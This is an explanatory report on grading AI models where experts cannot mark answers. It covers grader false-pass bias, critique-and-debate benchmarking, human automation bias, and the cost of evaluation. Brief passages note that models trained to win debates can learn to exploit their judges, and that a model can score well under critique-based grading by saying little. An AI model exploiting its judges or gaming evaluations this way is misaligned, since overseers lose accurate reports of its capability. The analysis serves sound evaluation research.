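Marks from another exam can still improve a grader. Training five small models on marks from the computer vision exam reduced their average error on the machine learning exam from 7.95 points to 5.36. Training on the machine learning exam's own marks reduced it to 3.54. Both exams came from one university and covered neighbouring subjects, so an evaluator who moves a grader from chemistry questions to legal memos, for example, should expect a smaller improvement and have experts mark a new sample.

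### The answers experts can't mark

All of these methods assume that the experts can mark any answer they draw. In an evaluation at the limits of human knowledge, they will mark the answers they understand and leave out the ones in doubt. Suppose A gives 2,000 answers and the experts can judge half of them:

| | Experts can judge | Experts can't judge | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
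| Correct | 700 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Wrong | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Wrong answers the grader accepts | 60 (20%) | 340 (68%) | 400 (50%) |
| Grader's score | 72.5% | 81.5% | 77% |

In this way, an evaluator can estimate a false-pass rate of 20% for A when the real rate is 50%. With a sample from the first column, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 76% and prediction-powered inference gives 74.5%. The experts' own average is 70%, also too high but closer to the true 60%, because the other two methods also use the grader's generous verdicts in the second column. Marking more answers from the first column narrows the interval around the estimate but does not correct the error.

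Real graders can also do well on clear cases and badly on subtle ones. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), commercial models told to ignore citation-style formatting still picked the right answer over a clearly wrong one at least 93% of the time. They had trouble with pairs of answers that reached the same correct result but differed in how completely they supported it. A hurried expert is likely to miss those differences too.

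For graders whose reliability varies, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating the two rates separately for different kinds of answers. But each kind needs its own labels, and the second column has none. Fiedler acknowledges that his diagnostics would not detect a mismatch between the answers people marked and the answers being scored.

### Looking for the missing cases

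Experts must not replace any answers in the evaluator's random sample. If an expert replaces an unreadable answer with a readable one without reporting it, the sample looks complete and nobody can see the bias. Experts should mark unreadable answers "not checkable" instead.

The next step is to compare the grader's scores on the answers the experts could judge with its scores on those they couldn't. In the table, it accepts 72.5% of the first group and 81.5% of the second. Models usually do worse on harder questions, so a higher acceptance rate for the answers the experts couldn't judge is a reason to suspect the grader. For an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 340 answers in each group. The experts only have to sort these answers into the two groups, which costs less than having them mark each one.

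Plotting the grader's error rate against difficulty can reveal a trend among the answers that experts marked. Suppose the grader accepts 8% of the wrong answers that took experts less than ten minutes to judge, 17% of those that took ten minutes to an hour, and 35% of those that took longer. If the groups are the same size, the average is 20%, but the rate rises with difficulty and may be higher still for answers that no expert could finish judging. Other measures of difficulty are the share of models that fail the question and how often two experts disagree about the answer. Habibullah and colleagues found that their trained graders' remaining errors were concentrated on students whose two human markers also disagreed.

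The plot needs many wrong answers. A sample of 100 from the first column contains only about 30, or ten for each of the three groups. If the grader accepts three of those ten, the 95% interval for its rate of accepting wrong answers runs from 7% to 65%. Even a flat line is only mildly reassuring, because the rate may jump for answers slightly harder than any that people marked.

The evaluator can test the procedure on tasks that have a reliable answer key. Checkers with less training label only the answers they feel able to judge, and the evaluator computes a corrected score from those labels and compares it with the score from the key. If the correction fails when the skipped answers are hard only for generalists, there is little reason to trust it when they are hard for specialists.

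The most direct test is to get labels for some of the skipped answers by giving experts more time or hiring a better-qualified one. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats expert ratings as a planned subsample and the unrated answers as missing data. Survey researchers handle missing replies similarly, by pursuing a random few of the people who didn't respond. Even 20 labels can be enough. If experts can judge 20 random answers from the second column, about ten will be wrong, and the grader will have accepted about seven of those. The 95% interval for its false-pass rate then runs from 35% to 93%, which excludes the 20% measured on the easier half.

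If nobody can judge even those 20, the evaluator can still show how much the score depends on the unknown rate. Assuming that the grader accepts 95% of correct answers in both halves, A's accuracy would be:

| Assumed false-pass rate on answers experts can't judge | Accuracy on those answers | Accuracy on all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 76% |
| 35% | 78% | 74% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 68% | 50% | 60% |
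| 80% | 10% | 40% |

Even carrying over the highest rate in the plot, 35%, would overstate A's accuracy by 14 points. Without assumptions about the grader, the experts' labels show only that A is right on about 70% of the answers the experts can judge, and on between 35% and 85% of the whole set.

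## Asking people to judge one claimed error at a time

If no expert can mark an answer, there are no labels for correcting a model grader. But someone who can't judge a 50-page proof as a whole may still be able to confirm that one step in it fails, and a single failed step shows that the proof is unsound.

For example, GPT-3.5 wrote a question about a radical, which in this case is the set of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients that have some power divisible by *x*² − 4. Suppose a model concludes, after two pages of ring theory, that *x* − 2 belongs to the set. A critic points out that when *x* = −2, *x*² − 4 is 0, so any polynomial divisible by it is also 0 at that value. But *x* − 2 is then −4, and no power of −4 is 0. A checker who has never studied ring theory can follow this objection in a minute and be sure that the answer is wrong.

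Marro and colleagues call this kind of evidence a witness. A person can check it by reading only a short excerpt of the answer, and if the witness is valid, the answer is wrong. A witness might also be an input that makes a program fail, an algebra mistake, or two passages that contradict each other. The answer may still be wrong even if the critics who looked found no witness.

Marro and colleagues designed Critique-Resilient Benchmarking to score models without a trusted answer key. Judges assess one claimed error at a time, and an answer counts as correct unless a critic points to a specific error and convinces the judges that it is real.

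### Three kinds of claim

A critic can make three kinds of claim:

- **The answer is incorrect.** The witness might be a counterexample or a failed calculation.
- **The question is ill-posed.** The witness might be two readings that lead to different answers, as with the equation *x*² = 1 when nobody has said which arithmetic applies.
- **The answer is too obscure to check.** The witness is a specific gap, such as a major claim without a justification or a symbol that the answer never defines.

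A successful claim that an answer is too obscure to check counts against it just as an error does. The score therefore combines wrong answers with uncheckable ones, and an evaluator should report the two separately.

### From a question to a verdict

The procedure has six steps:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. All the other models look for faults in both. If the judges uphold a single claim, the question is dropped, so a model can't gain by asking something that it can't answer itself.
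2. Each of the other models answers the question. A model that gives up loses.
3. The question-writer reads each answer and either accepts it, in which case the answerer wins, or makes a claim against it.
4. The two models debate the claim for up to five turns each. Either can concede early.
5. All the models except those two judge the claim. A unanimous verdict is final.
6. If the judges disagree, people decide. They see the claim, the witness and the debate. If they can't resolve the claim, the case is dropped and counts for neither side.

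The judges rule only on the critic's claim. If the answer is wrong but the critic has misdiagnosed the error, they must reject the claim, and the answerer wins even though the judges know that the answer is faulty. This keeps the judges' task small but lets some wrong answers pass. The rules also treat a concession as proof that the critic was right, so a model that concedes too easily will lose points on correct answers.

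### Turning verdicts into a ranking

Nobody labels the questions as easy or hard. Marro and colleagues instead estimate the difficulty of each question and the strength of each answerer together, using the formula

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*s* − *d*)),

where *s* is the answerer's strength and *d* is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. A model with a strength of 2 has a 69% chance on a question of difficulty 1.2 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3. A program searches for the strengths and difficulties that best fit all the wins and losses.

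A question's difficulty is the usual difficulty of its writer's questions plus an adjustment for that particular question. In the example, 1.2 might be 0.9 for the writer plus 0.3 for the question. The writer's part also gives a second ranking, of models by how difficult their questions usually are.

But this second ranking mixes two abilities, writing hard questions and finding errors. An answer can survive because the question was easy or because the question's writer missed an error, so a careless critic looks the same in the ranking as a writer of easy questions. Marro and colleagues considered giving each model a separate score as a critic but abandoned the idea for this reason.

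The scores are also relative. The method sets the answerers' average strength to zero, so if all the models improved equally, their scores as answerers would stay the same. Readers can't tell from a score what share of a model's answers is correct.

### Eight models and 44 disputed answers

Marro and colleagues tested the method on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352. The seven other models could each answer every question, so there were 2,464 possible answers.

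Models had up to five tries at writing a valid question. The four strongest succeeded in every area, but GPT-3.5 succeeded in only 8 of the 44. Dropping the invalid questions left 271 questions and 1,897 attempts to answer them:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The answerer gave no answer | 78 |
| The question-writer accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The model judges unanimously upheld a claim against the answer | 566 |
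| The model judges unanimously rejected the claim | 10 |
| The claim went to people | 44 |

(The published counts add up to two more than the total.)

The human judges had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They could skip questions outside their competence and use any tool, including language models. A second person reviewed low-confidence verdicts, and a third settled disagreements. The work took about 90 person-hours. People judged 186 claims, counting those about the questions, earlier attempts and preliminary experiments. If the 90 hours cover all of them, each claim took roughly half an hour.

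The resulting ranking of answerers correlated with the models' results on three mathematics contests at 0.82 to 0.85. Scores computed from some of the questions also predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for a simple baseline. Marro and colleagues then replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn, and the ranking of answerers either stayed the same or had two neighbours swap places. They conclude that even GPT-3.5 can reliably settle disputes between much stronger models.

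### How strong this evidence is

The correlations are less impressive than they look because the models fall into two widely separated groups. Four models scored above 80% on all three contests, and the other four scored below 30%. A ranking that put the stronger group first and ordered the models within each group at random would have a correlation of 0.76 on average. The experiment therefore shows that the method can distinguish GPT-5.2 from GPT-4o, but it provides little evidence about whether the method can rank frontier models correctly, which is the purpose of a benchmark for answers that people can't understand.

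The contests also have answers that people already know. A first test needs such answers, because a method can be validated only where the truth can be checked another way, but this leaves open whether the method works on harder material. The published sample questions are at the level of a graduate textbook, so mathematicians could have marked a sample of complete answers and measured how many of the surviving answers were wrong.

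Marro and colleagues instead used verdicts from a newer model, GPT-5.4, as the ground truth. By that standard, between 16% and 99% of a model's answers were correct, while the critics' verdicts matched GPT-5.4's in 88% to 96% of cases. They infer that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. That may be true, but GPT-5.4 graded without an answer key, so it could have made the same mistakes as the critics.

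The test of weak judges is limited because people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 outcomes (about 2%), so replacing them with any other judge could not have changed the ranking much. The weak models' agreement with people on individual claims is better evidence, though the people may have consulted similar models before deciding.

### Errors that no critic raises

Of the 1,226 answers counted as successes, 1,201 passed because the question-writer accepted them, and no person or other model had to agree. The procedure checks the question-writer's own answer much more thoroughly, because all seven other models can challenge it.

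A single critic is enough if it finds most errors. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and the critic catches 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Then 82 answers survive, and 98% of them are correct. But if the critic misses 10 of the 20 because it makes the same errors as the answerer, and catches 9 of the other 10, then 91 answers survive and only 88% are correct. Having every model criticise every answer would help catch oversights, but not errors that all the models share.

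The procedure sends people the claims on which the model judges disagree, but judges with the same false belief will agree, so people won't see the error. Suppose seven of the eight models believe a false theorem, and one of the seven writes a question that depends on it. The other six examine the writer's answer and find nothing wrong. If the eighth model objects, those six judge the objection and may reject it unanimously. The question then stays in the benchmark, and the eighth model may lose points for answering it correctly.

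To look for undetected errors, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question. It flagged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) as contradictory. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. Marro and colleagues suggest that their method misses fewer errors as models improve. But the comparison can't detect an error that both answers share, and accurate models share more of their errors than weak ones do. The low rate among frontier models could therefore mean that they are nearly always right or that they are often wrong in the same way.

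An evaluator can detect some of these failures by sending people a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. Each comes with a specific claim, so it is no harder to read than a disputed one. Answers that nobody challenged are harder to check, because a person would have to search for errors without help. For those, the evaluator can insert known errors into correct answers and count how many the critics find. But planted errors won't reveal a false belief that the critics share, so some questions also need an independent answer key.

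### When a critique helps a weaker judge

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking relies on debate, an older idea from AI safety research in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in a false argument will recognise it once an opponent points it out.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a version close to the one that evaluators need. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Programs could check the answers, so the researchers knew which were correct. In a comparison condition, the judge saw the answer and the first model's defence of it, but not the second copy's response.

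The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. On a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, the judges improved by 7 to 16 points, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Their false-pass rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected roughly the same share of correct answers.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. It was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to add. The judges also checked the answers far less often once a critic had given an opinion, and treated that opinion as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether a critic is a better grader than the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before relying on the critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both tests are cheap to run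 on tasks with known answers.

Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, and one independent critique gave most of the benefit, so the five-turn debates in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking may not be necessary, at least when the witness is easy to check.

The best recent result with human judges is positive but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. The debates raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy hardly changed (51% before,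 49% after).

Guessing between two statements would give 50%. Judging from the percentages, the main debate condition probably had 92 judges, which would put the 95% interval around 57.6% at about 47% to 67%. Debate clearly moved people away from their false beliefs, but this doesn't show that they could then reliably tell truth from falsehood. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this difference was far from statistically significant. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%.

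Models gained less from the same debates. When nobody had first tried to give them a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, while the opposite happened in diverse panels.

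Carro and colleagues review earlier debate experiments, which also had mixed results. Debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Training models to win debates can also teach them to exploit the judge.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a cooperative alternative to debate, in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and present what they agree on. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but lowered it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for stronger ones. I think it suits evaluations poorly because a judge who sees only the agreement has no objection to check, and the two models may have agreed on a mistake.

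In Carro and colleagues' debates, a person with no knowledge of supersonic aircraft had to decide which of two stories was more believable. Judging a witness is different because the judge can check it. In the radical example, the judge can put −2 into the polynomial and look at the result. The mixed results for debate are therefore weak evidence against witnesses, but they are a good reason to reject any claim that requires the judge to trust the critic.

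### Automation bias

Judges who can check a claim may still not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. These biases reinforce each other when a person starts from a model's answer and looks for mistakes in it.

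In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 two-option questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answers, which they knew were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

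The list didn't improve accuracy. People with it got 73% of the questions right and people without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted every answer without doing any research would have scored at least as well as either group.

Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though it raised their confidence in correct answers more. One participant accepted a wrong answer because nothing had "specifically disputed" it. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking similarly counts an unchallenged answer as correct, but its critics have an incentive to find errors because the question-writer wins when an answer fails.

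Poor advice was part of the problem. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The participants were also not specialists, so people who know the field might have done better. Recchia and colleagues say their results don't rule out stronger methods such as debates over several rounds.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and suggest that the improvement may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. On questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they didn't talk to the model at all before answering. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5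 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one.

People can raise the score without any oversight by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and a model is right on 70% of those 40 and 70% of the other 60. The person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, getting 42 of them right. The pair scores 82, well above the model's 70, but the person has accepted all 18 of the model's errors on the questions they didn't know.

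A stronger adviser can make the judge less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the study, cites an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger models. The judges' accuracy fell because the advising model in this type of experiment has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time.

### Testing the judges of claims

Critics can report faults that don't exist. Marro and colleagues define a verifier as never upholding an invalid witness, but an evaluator has to measure how often that happens. The model judges in their experiment unanimously upheld 566 claims and rejected 10. Those totals could mean either that the critics were nearly always right or that the judges were too easily convinced.

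An evaluator can estimate how often a judge accepts false claims of error by mixing in some against answers known to be correct. If the judge upholds 3 of 20 such claims, the estimated error rate on false claims is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38%. The false claims should be as fluent and confident as the real ones, because rejecting clumsy claims doesn't show that a judge can reject convincing ones.

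A judge should check the witness against the relevant excerpt and record a verdict before reading the debate or asking a language model for help. If many verdicts change afterwards, the evaluator should find out whether the judges noticed something new in the mathematics or deferred to a better-written argument. A judge who can't check the witness without help should choose "unresolved", and the evaluator should report these cases rather than drop them.

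### Which fields have witnesses

Marro and colleagues name mathematics, computer science and mechanism design (the design of rules for auctions and similar systems) as suitable fields. They warn against using the method for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis. But most fields contain some errors that have witnesses and others that don't:

| Answer | An error with a witness | An error without one |
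|---|---|---|
| Proof | A lemma that has a counterexample | A false claim that some object exists |
| Program | A wrong output for a particular input | A structure that will be hard to maintain |
| Plan said to be the cheapest possible | A cheaper plan | A poor choice of what to minimise |
| Research report | A source that contradicts the sentence citing it | A misleading emphasis |
| Forecast | Probabilities of exclusive outcomes that add up to more than 100% | A probability that is too high |
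| Policy advice | A misquoted law | A bad compromise between two aims |

False claims that something exists are hard to refute, even in mathematics. No single counterexample can refute the claim that a certain kind of network exists, so the critic would have to rule out every possible network. The critic can still claim obscurity if the answer neither shows such a network nor proves that one must exist. The answerer then has the burden of proof, which is reasonable in mathematics but often impossible to meet in history or politics.

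A research report contains enough checkable statements for critics to work on. But if an evaluator scores it only on the claims that critics fail to refute, a model can do well by saying very little, since a vague sentence gives critics nothing to disprove. The task therefore has to specify what the report must state, such as a figure for each year and a source for each figure, and an answer that leaves one out should fail.

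## Estimating the cost, and whether it grows faster than capability

At $150 an hour, the 90 person-hours that people spent judging claims for Marro and colleagues would cost $13,500. Experts who read whole answers cost more, and the bill rises as tasks get longer. An evaluator pays some of the costs once and others again for every model tested:

total cost = writing the tasks + checking the key + models × repeats × (running + grading).

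### What each part costs

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and graded the results against rubrics with 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. They report that each rubric took an expert several full days, and that a person needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. If "several days" means five eight-hour days, "tens of hours" means 30, and an expert costs $150 an hour, the costs for all 20 papers are:

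| Part | Cost | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rubrics | $120,000 | Once |
| Running an agent based on OpenAI's o1 | $8,000 | Every model and every repeat |
| Grading with o3-mini | $1,320 | Every model and every repeat |
| Grading with o1 | $16,600 | Every model and every repeat |
| Grading by people | $90,000 | Every model and every repeat |

Grading with o1 would have cost $830 per paper, twice as much as producing the work. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini instead because it cost $66 per paper and performed almost as well. On a score that penalises both false passes and false failures, o3-mini reached 0.83 out of 1 and o1 reached 0.84. The researchers still had to grade attempts at five papers by hand to measure how good the graders were.

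Running an agent and grading it with o3-mini costs $9,320 per pass through the benchmark. After 13 passes, these costs exceed the $120,000 for writing. Repeated runs are therefore the main expense for a benchmark that many developers use, but the experts are the main expense if it tests only three or four models once.

PaperBench doesn't separate writing a rubric from checking it, because one of each paper's original authors helped develop the rubric. For tasks with a separate answer key, the builder can estimate the checking cost from how long the tasks take an expert. Suppose 100 tasks would each take an expert eight hours, checking a reference answer takes as long as producing it, and three reviewers check every answer. At $150 an hour, checking would cost 100 × 8 × 3 × $150, or $360,000.

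Running costs vary even more than grading costs. For their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per attempt. But *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that a single task from a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and its harness.

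Spending more doesn't reliably raise the score. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares two agents on a web-navigation benchmark. One cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while the other cost $171 and completed 42%. Kapoor and colleagues also found that giving models more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most comparisons. An evaluator who wants to know the best a model can do may have to pay to test several harnesses, including bad ones.

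### What repeated runs add

Most of these figures are for a single attempt at each task. Agents can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators have to repeat the test to measure reliability. Hugging Face calculates that eight runs would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000.

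Repeating each task can change the conclusion. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% if it must succeed on all eight attempts. If the agent had an independent 60% chance on every attempt at every task, it would succeed all eight times on only 1.7% of the tasks. The 25% suggests that the agent is reliable on some tasks but inconsistent or almost always unsuccessful on others, which a single attempt at each task can't show.

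Repeating the same tasks doesn't add to the cost of writing them or checking the answer key, but it can't correct errors in the key. If money is short and the builder hasn't measured the key's error rate, it makes sense to spend on the key before spending on repeats.

### Testing on fewer items

Evaluators could once avoid most of the running costs. HELM, a suite of language-model tests from 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. According to Hugging Face, researchers later cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking. Others estimated scores on MMLU's 14,000 questions from 100 of them, with an error of about 2%. This works because many questions in a large test give the same information about which model is better.

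Agent benchmarks have fewer redundant questions to remove. They often contain only dozens or hundreds of tasks, each of them long. Ndzomga tested a simple rule on eight agent benchmarks, keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. Tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails don't help determine which agent is better.

On the seven benchmarks with enough such tasks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. If every task costs about the same, that cuts the cost of testing by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face gives the factor as 2 to 3.5. The shorter tests preserved the ranking of agents well, with an average correlation of 0.91, but they were much worse at predicting an agent's score on the full benchmark. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the shorter tests for claims about absolute capability.

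The savings are also smaller at the frontier of capability, for two reasons:

- The builder can't apply the rule until about five to ten agents have taken the full test, and closer to 15 for stable results. By then the builder has already paid to write every task and check its answer.
- The rule discards the hardest tasks. None of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős would have qualified, since at most one of the five models resolved any of them in the main test.

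When Ndzomga kept only the hardest tasks instead, the correlation with the full ranking fell to 0.64. But a builder who wants a benchmark to last has to include tasks that today's models fail and pay to check those answers too.

Some benchmarks allow almost no saving. In The Well, a collection of physics simulations, the evaluator has to train a new model design 80 times, for 12 hours each time, before comparing it with others. Hugging Face estimates that this costs about $2,400 per design, and knows of no general way to shorten tests that involve training.

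### Faster than which measure of capability?

If the 100 tasks in the checking example grow from 8 hours to 64 hours each, the cost rises from $360,000 to $2.88 million, assuming the same three reviewers and hourly rate. Whether that is faster than capability has grown depends on how capability is measured.

METR measures capability by task length. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. If a model's horizon rises from 8 to 64 hours, its capability on this scale has risen eightfold. The checking cost has grown at the same rate, because the builder still pays $45,000 for each hour of task length.

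Another evaluator might count each doubling of task length as one step of progress. Going from 8 to 64 hours takes three steps, each of which doubles the cost. Measured this way, cost grows exponentially with capability, although the models and the amounts paid are the same as before.

Cost also grows exponentially with time if task length doubles at regular intervals. METR (2026) gives three estimates of the doubling time, depending on where the trend starts. The last column shows how soon an evaluator who keeps up with the models would face the $2.88 million bill instead of the $360,000 one:

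| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Time from 8 to 64 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 13 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 9 months |

Neither scale is clearly right, because multiplying task length by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but did rise outside that range. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

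If checking costs are proportional to task length, they rise tenfold between 3 and 30 minutes, and tenfold again between 30 minutes and 5 hours. On Fithian's scale, the gain in capability is small over the first range and much larger over the second. So a claim that evaluation costs are growing faster than capability needs to specify the capability scale and the range of tasks.

### When checking costs outgrow task length

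Even if we measure capability by task length, the cost of checking answers can grow faster than capability. Longer answers have more places for errors, so the builder may need more reviewers per answer as well as more hours from each reviewer.

Suppose a reference answer has *L* steps, each with a 1% chance of an error. Each reviewer reads the whole answer and independently catches half of the errors in it. After *R* reviewers, the expected number of errors left is

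0.01 × *L* × (1/2)^*R*.

The builder wants this to be at most 0.05, which means that about one answer in 20 still contains an error. An answer with 100 steps starts with one expected error. Four reviewers would leave 1/16, or about 0.06, which is slightly too many, so the builder needs five. An answer with 800 steps starts with eight expected errors and needs eight reviewers:

| Steps | Expected errors at the start | Reviewers | Steps × reviewers |
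|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 500 |
| 800 | 8 | 8 | 6,400 |
| 6,400 | 64 | 11 | 70,400 |

The 800-step answer is eight times as long as the 100-step answer but costs 12.8 times as much to check. If a reviewer takes eight hours to check 100 steps, checking 100 tasks costs $600,000 with 100-step answers and $7.68 million with 800-step answers.

The cost grows somewhat faster than length. Each doubling of length doubles the number of errors, and one more reviewer is enough to halve it again. The next eightfold increase in length, from 800 steps to 6,400, multiplies the cost by 11, mostly because of the added length itself. For later eightfold increases, the multiplier gets closer to eight.

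The 1% error rate may also be too pessimistic for long tasks. A model that makes an error on 1% of its steps has only about a 0.03% chance of completing 800 steps without one. If any error ruins the answer, a model that completes 800-step tasks half of the time must have an error rate of about 0.09% per step. It then makes about 0.7 errors per answer, as does an older model that completes 100-step tasks half of the time. Four reviewers are enough in both cases, so the cost is again proportional to length. The cost grows faster than that if whoever writes the reference answers doesn't improve as the tasks get longer, which is more likely for human experts than for models.

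The calculation also assumes that reviewers miss errors independently, which is too optimistic. If one error in ten is invisible to every reviewer, then however many people read the answer, an average of 0.1 errors will remain in 100 steps, twice the target, and 0.8 in 800 steps. A projection that counts only reviewer hours leaves out the cost of finding these errors some other way.

### When the cost stays flat

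If a program can check the answers, the cost of checking does not have to grow with the length of the work. Someone still has to review the tests, and the agents still cost more to run as the work gets longer, but these costs can be small next to $2.88 million. FrontierMath Erdős allows $300 per attempt, so 100 attempts cost at most $30,000.

Builders can also keep the total cost from rising by using fewer tasks. Checking twelve 64-hour tasks, with three reviewers each, costs $345,600, slightly less than checking 100 eight-hour tasks. But the score becomes less precise, and for a model that solves half the tasks, the 95% interval widens from about 10 points either way to about 28. Twelve tasks can show that models have begun to do a new kind of work, but they usually can't show which of two similar models does it better.

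AI can reduce the work of building the evaluation. Adamczewski guessed that it doubles his speed. If it also doubled checkers' speed, the cost would halve. That would offset only one doubling of task length, which takes between three and six and a half months on METR's trends. To keep the cost level for longer, AI would have to double the checkers' speed again each time task length doubled.

AI has been less help in choosing what to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful.

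Falling prices are a third source of help. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year. At those rates, a task that costs $1,000 this year would cost between about $1 and $111 next year at the same level of performance. An evaluator can therefore repeat last year's tests cheaply with a newer model.

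This year's strongest models are not cheap, and reasoning models often do better when the evaluator spends more on running them. Cottier expects thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Cheaper computing doesn't reduce human reviewers' fees, so their time will make up a growing share of the cost unless models take over some of the checking.

### Whether the benefits keep pace

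Spending more on evaluation is reasonable if the results are worth more. On Epoch AI's podcast, the host raised the pessimistic case with Adamczewski and Burnham that builders now spend millions of dollars on a benchmark, and within a year or two models score too highly for it to be useful for comparing them. Adamczewski agreed that benchmarks for more impressive tasks cost more to create. But he thinks the benefits might keep pace with the costs, because knowing what AI can do becomes more important as AI becomes more powerful. If every other benchmark had become too easy, the only team with a harder one would have something extremely valuable.

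Burnham suggests measuring the budget for benchmarks as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. He also argues that a benchmark can be useful even if models solve all of it on release day, because it shows that models can do those tasks. He advises builders to try a few tasks on current models first and release small benchmarks more often, so that they don't discover this only after six months of work.

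The cost looks modest compared with industry budgets, and a company that sells a frontier language model could afford it even with the larger number of reviewers. Hugging Face puts the cost of training such a model at $50 million to $100 million. Checking the 64-hour tasks for $2.88 million would add 3% to 6% to that, and the $7.68 million for the larger number of reviewers would add 8% to 15%.

A university group probably couldn't afford to evaluate frontier agents independently. Hugging Face observes that one pass through GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829, more than some graduate students' travel budget for a year. Academics, journalists and government institutes that want to run such tests are limited by money before they are limited by technical ability. The people who would benefit from an independent evaluation are often not the ones who would pay for it, so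 it may not happen even when its value to society exceeds its cost. If only AI companies can pay for evaluations, they will end up evaluating themselves.

Some of the spending is avoidable. Hugging Face points out that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same models on the same tests, because earlier evaluators published only a total score. If evaluators published the result of every attempt, the next group could spend its money on repeats or new tasks instead, and more people could look for errors in the answer key.

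Cottier's two trends are another reason to pay for testing early. When a capability first appears, testing for it is expensive and few people can afford to use it. A year later, both testing and using it are cheap, and many more people have access to it. An evaluator who waits for the price to fall saves money but gives everyone else less time to prepare. This argument is strongest for dangerous capabilities. Waiting does little harm if a benchmark only compares two coding assistants.

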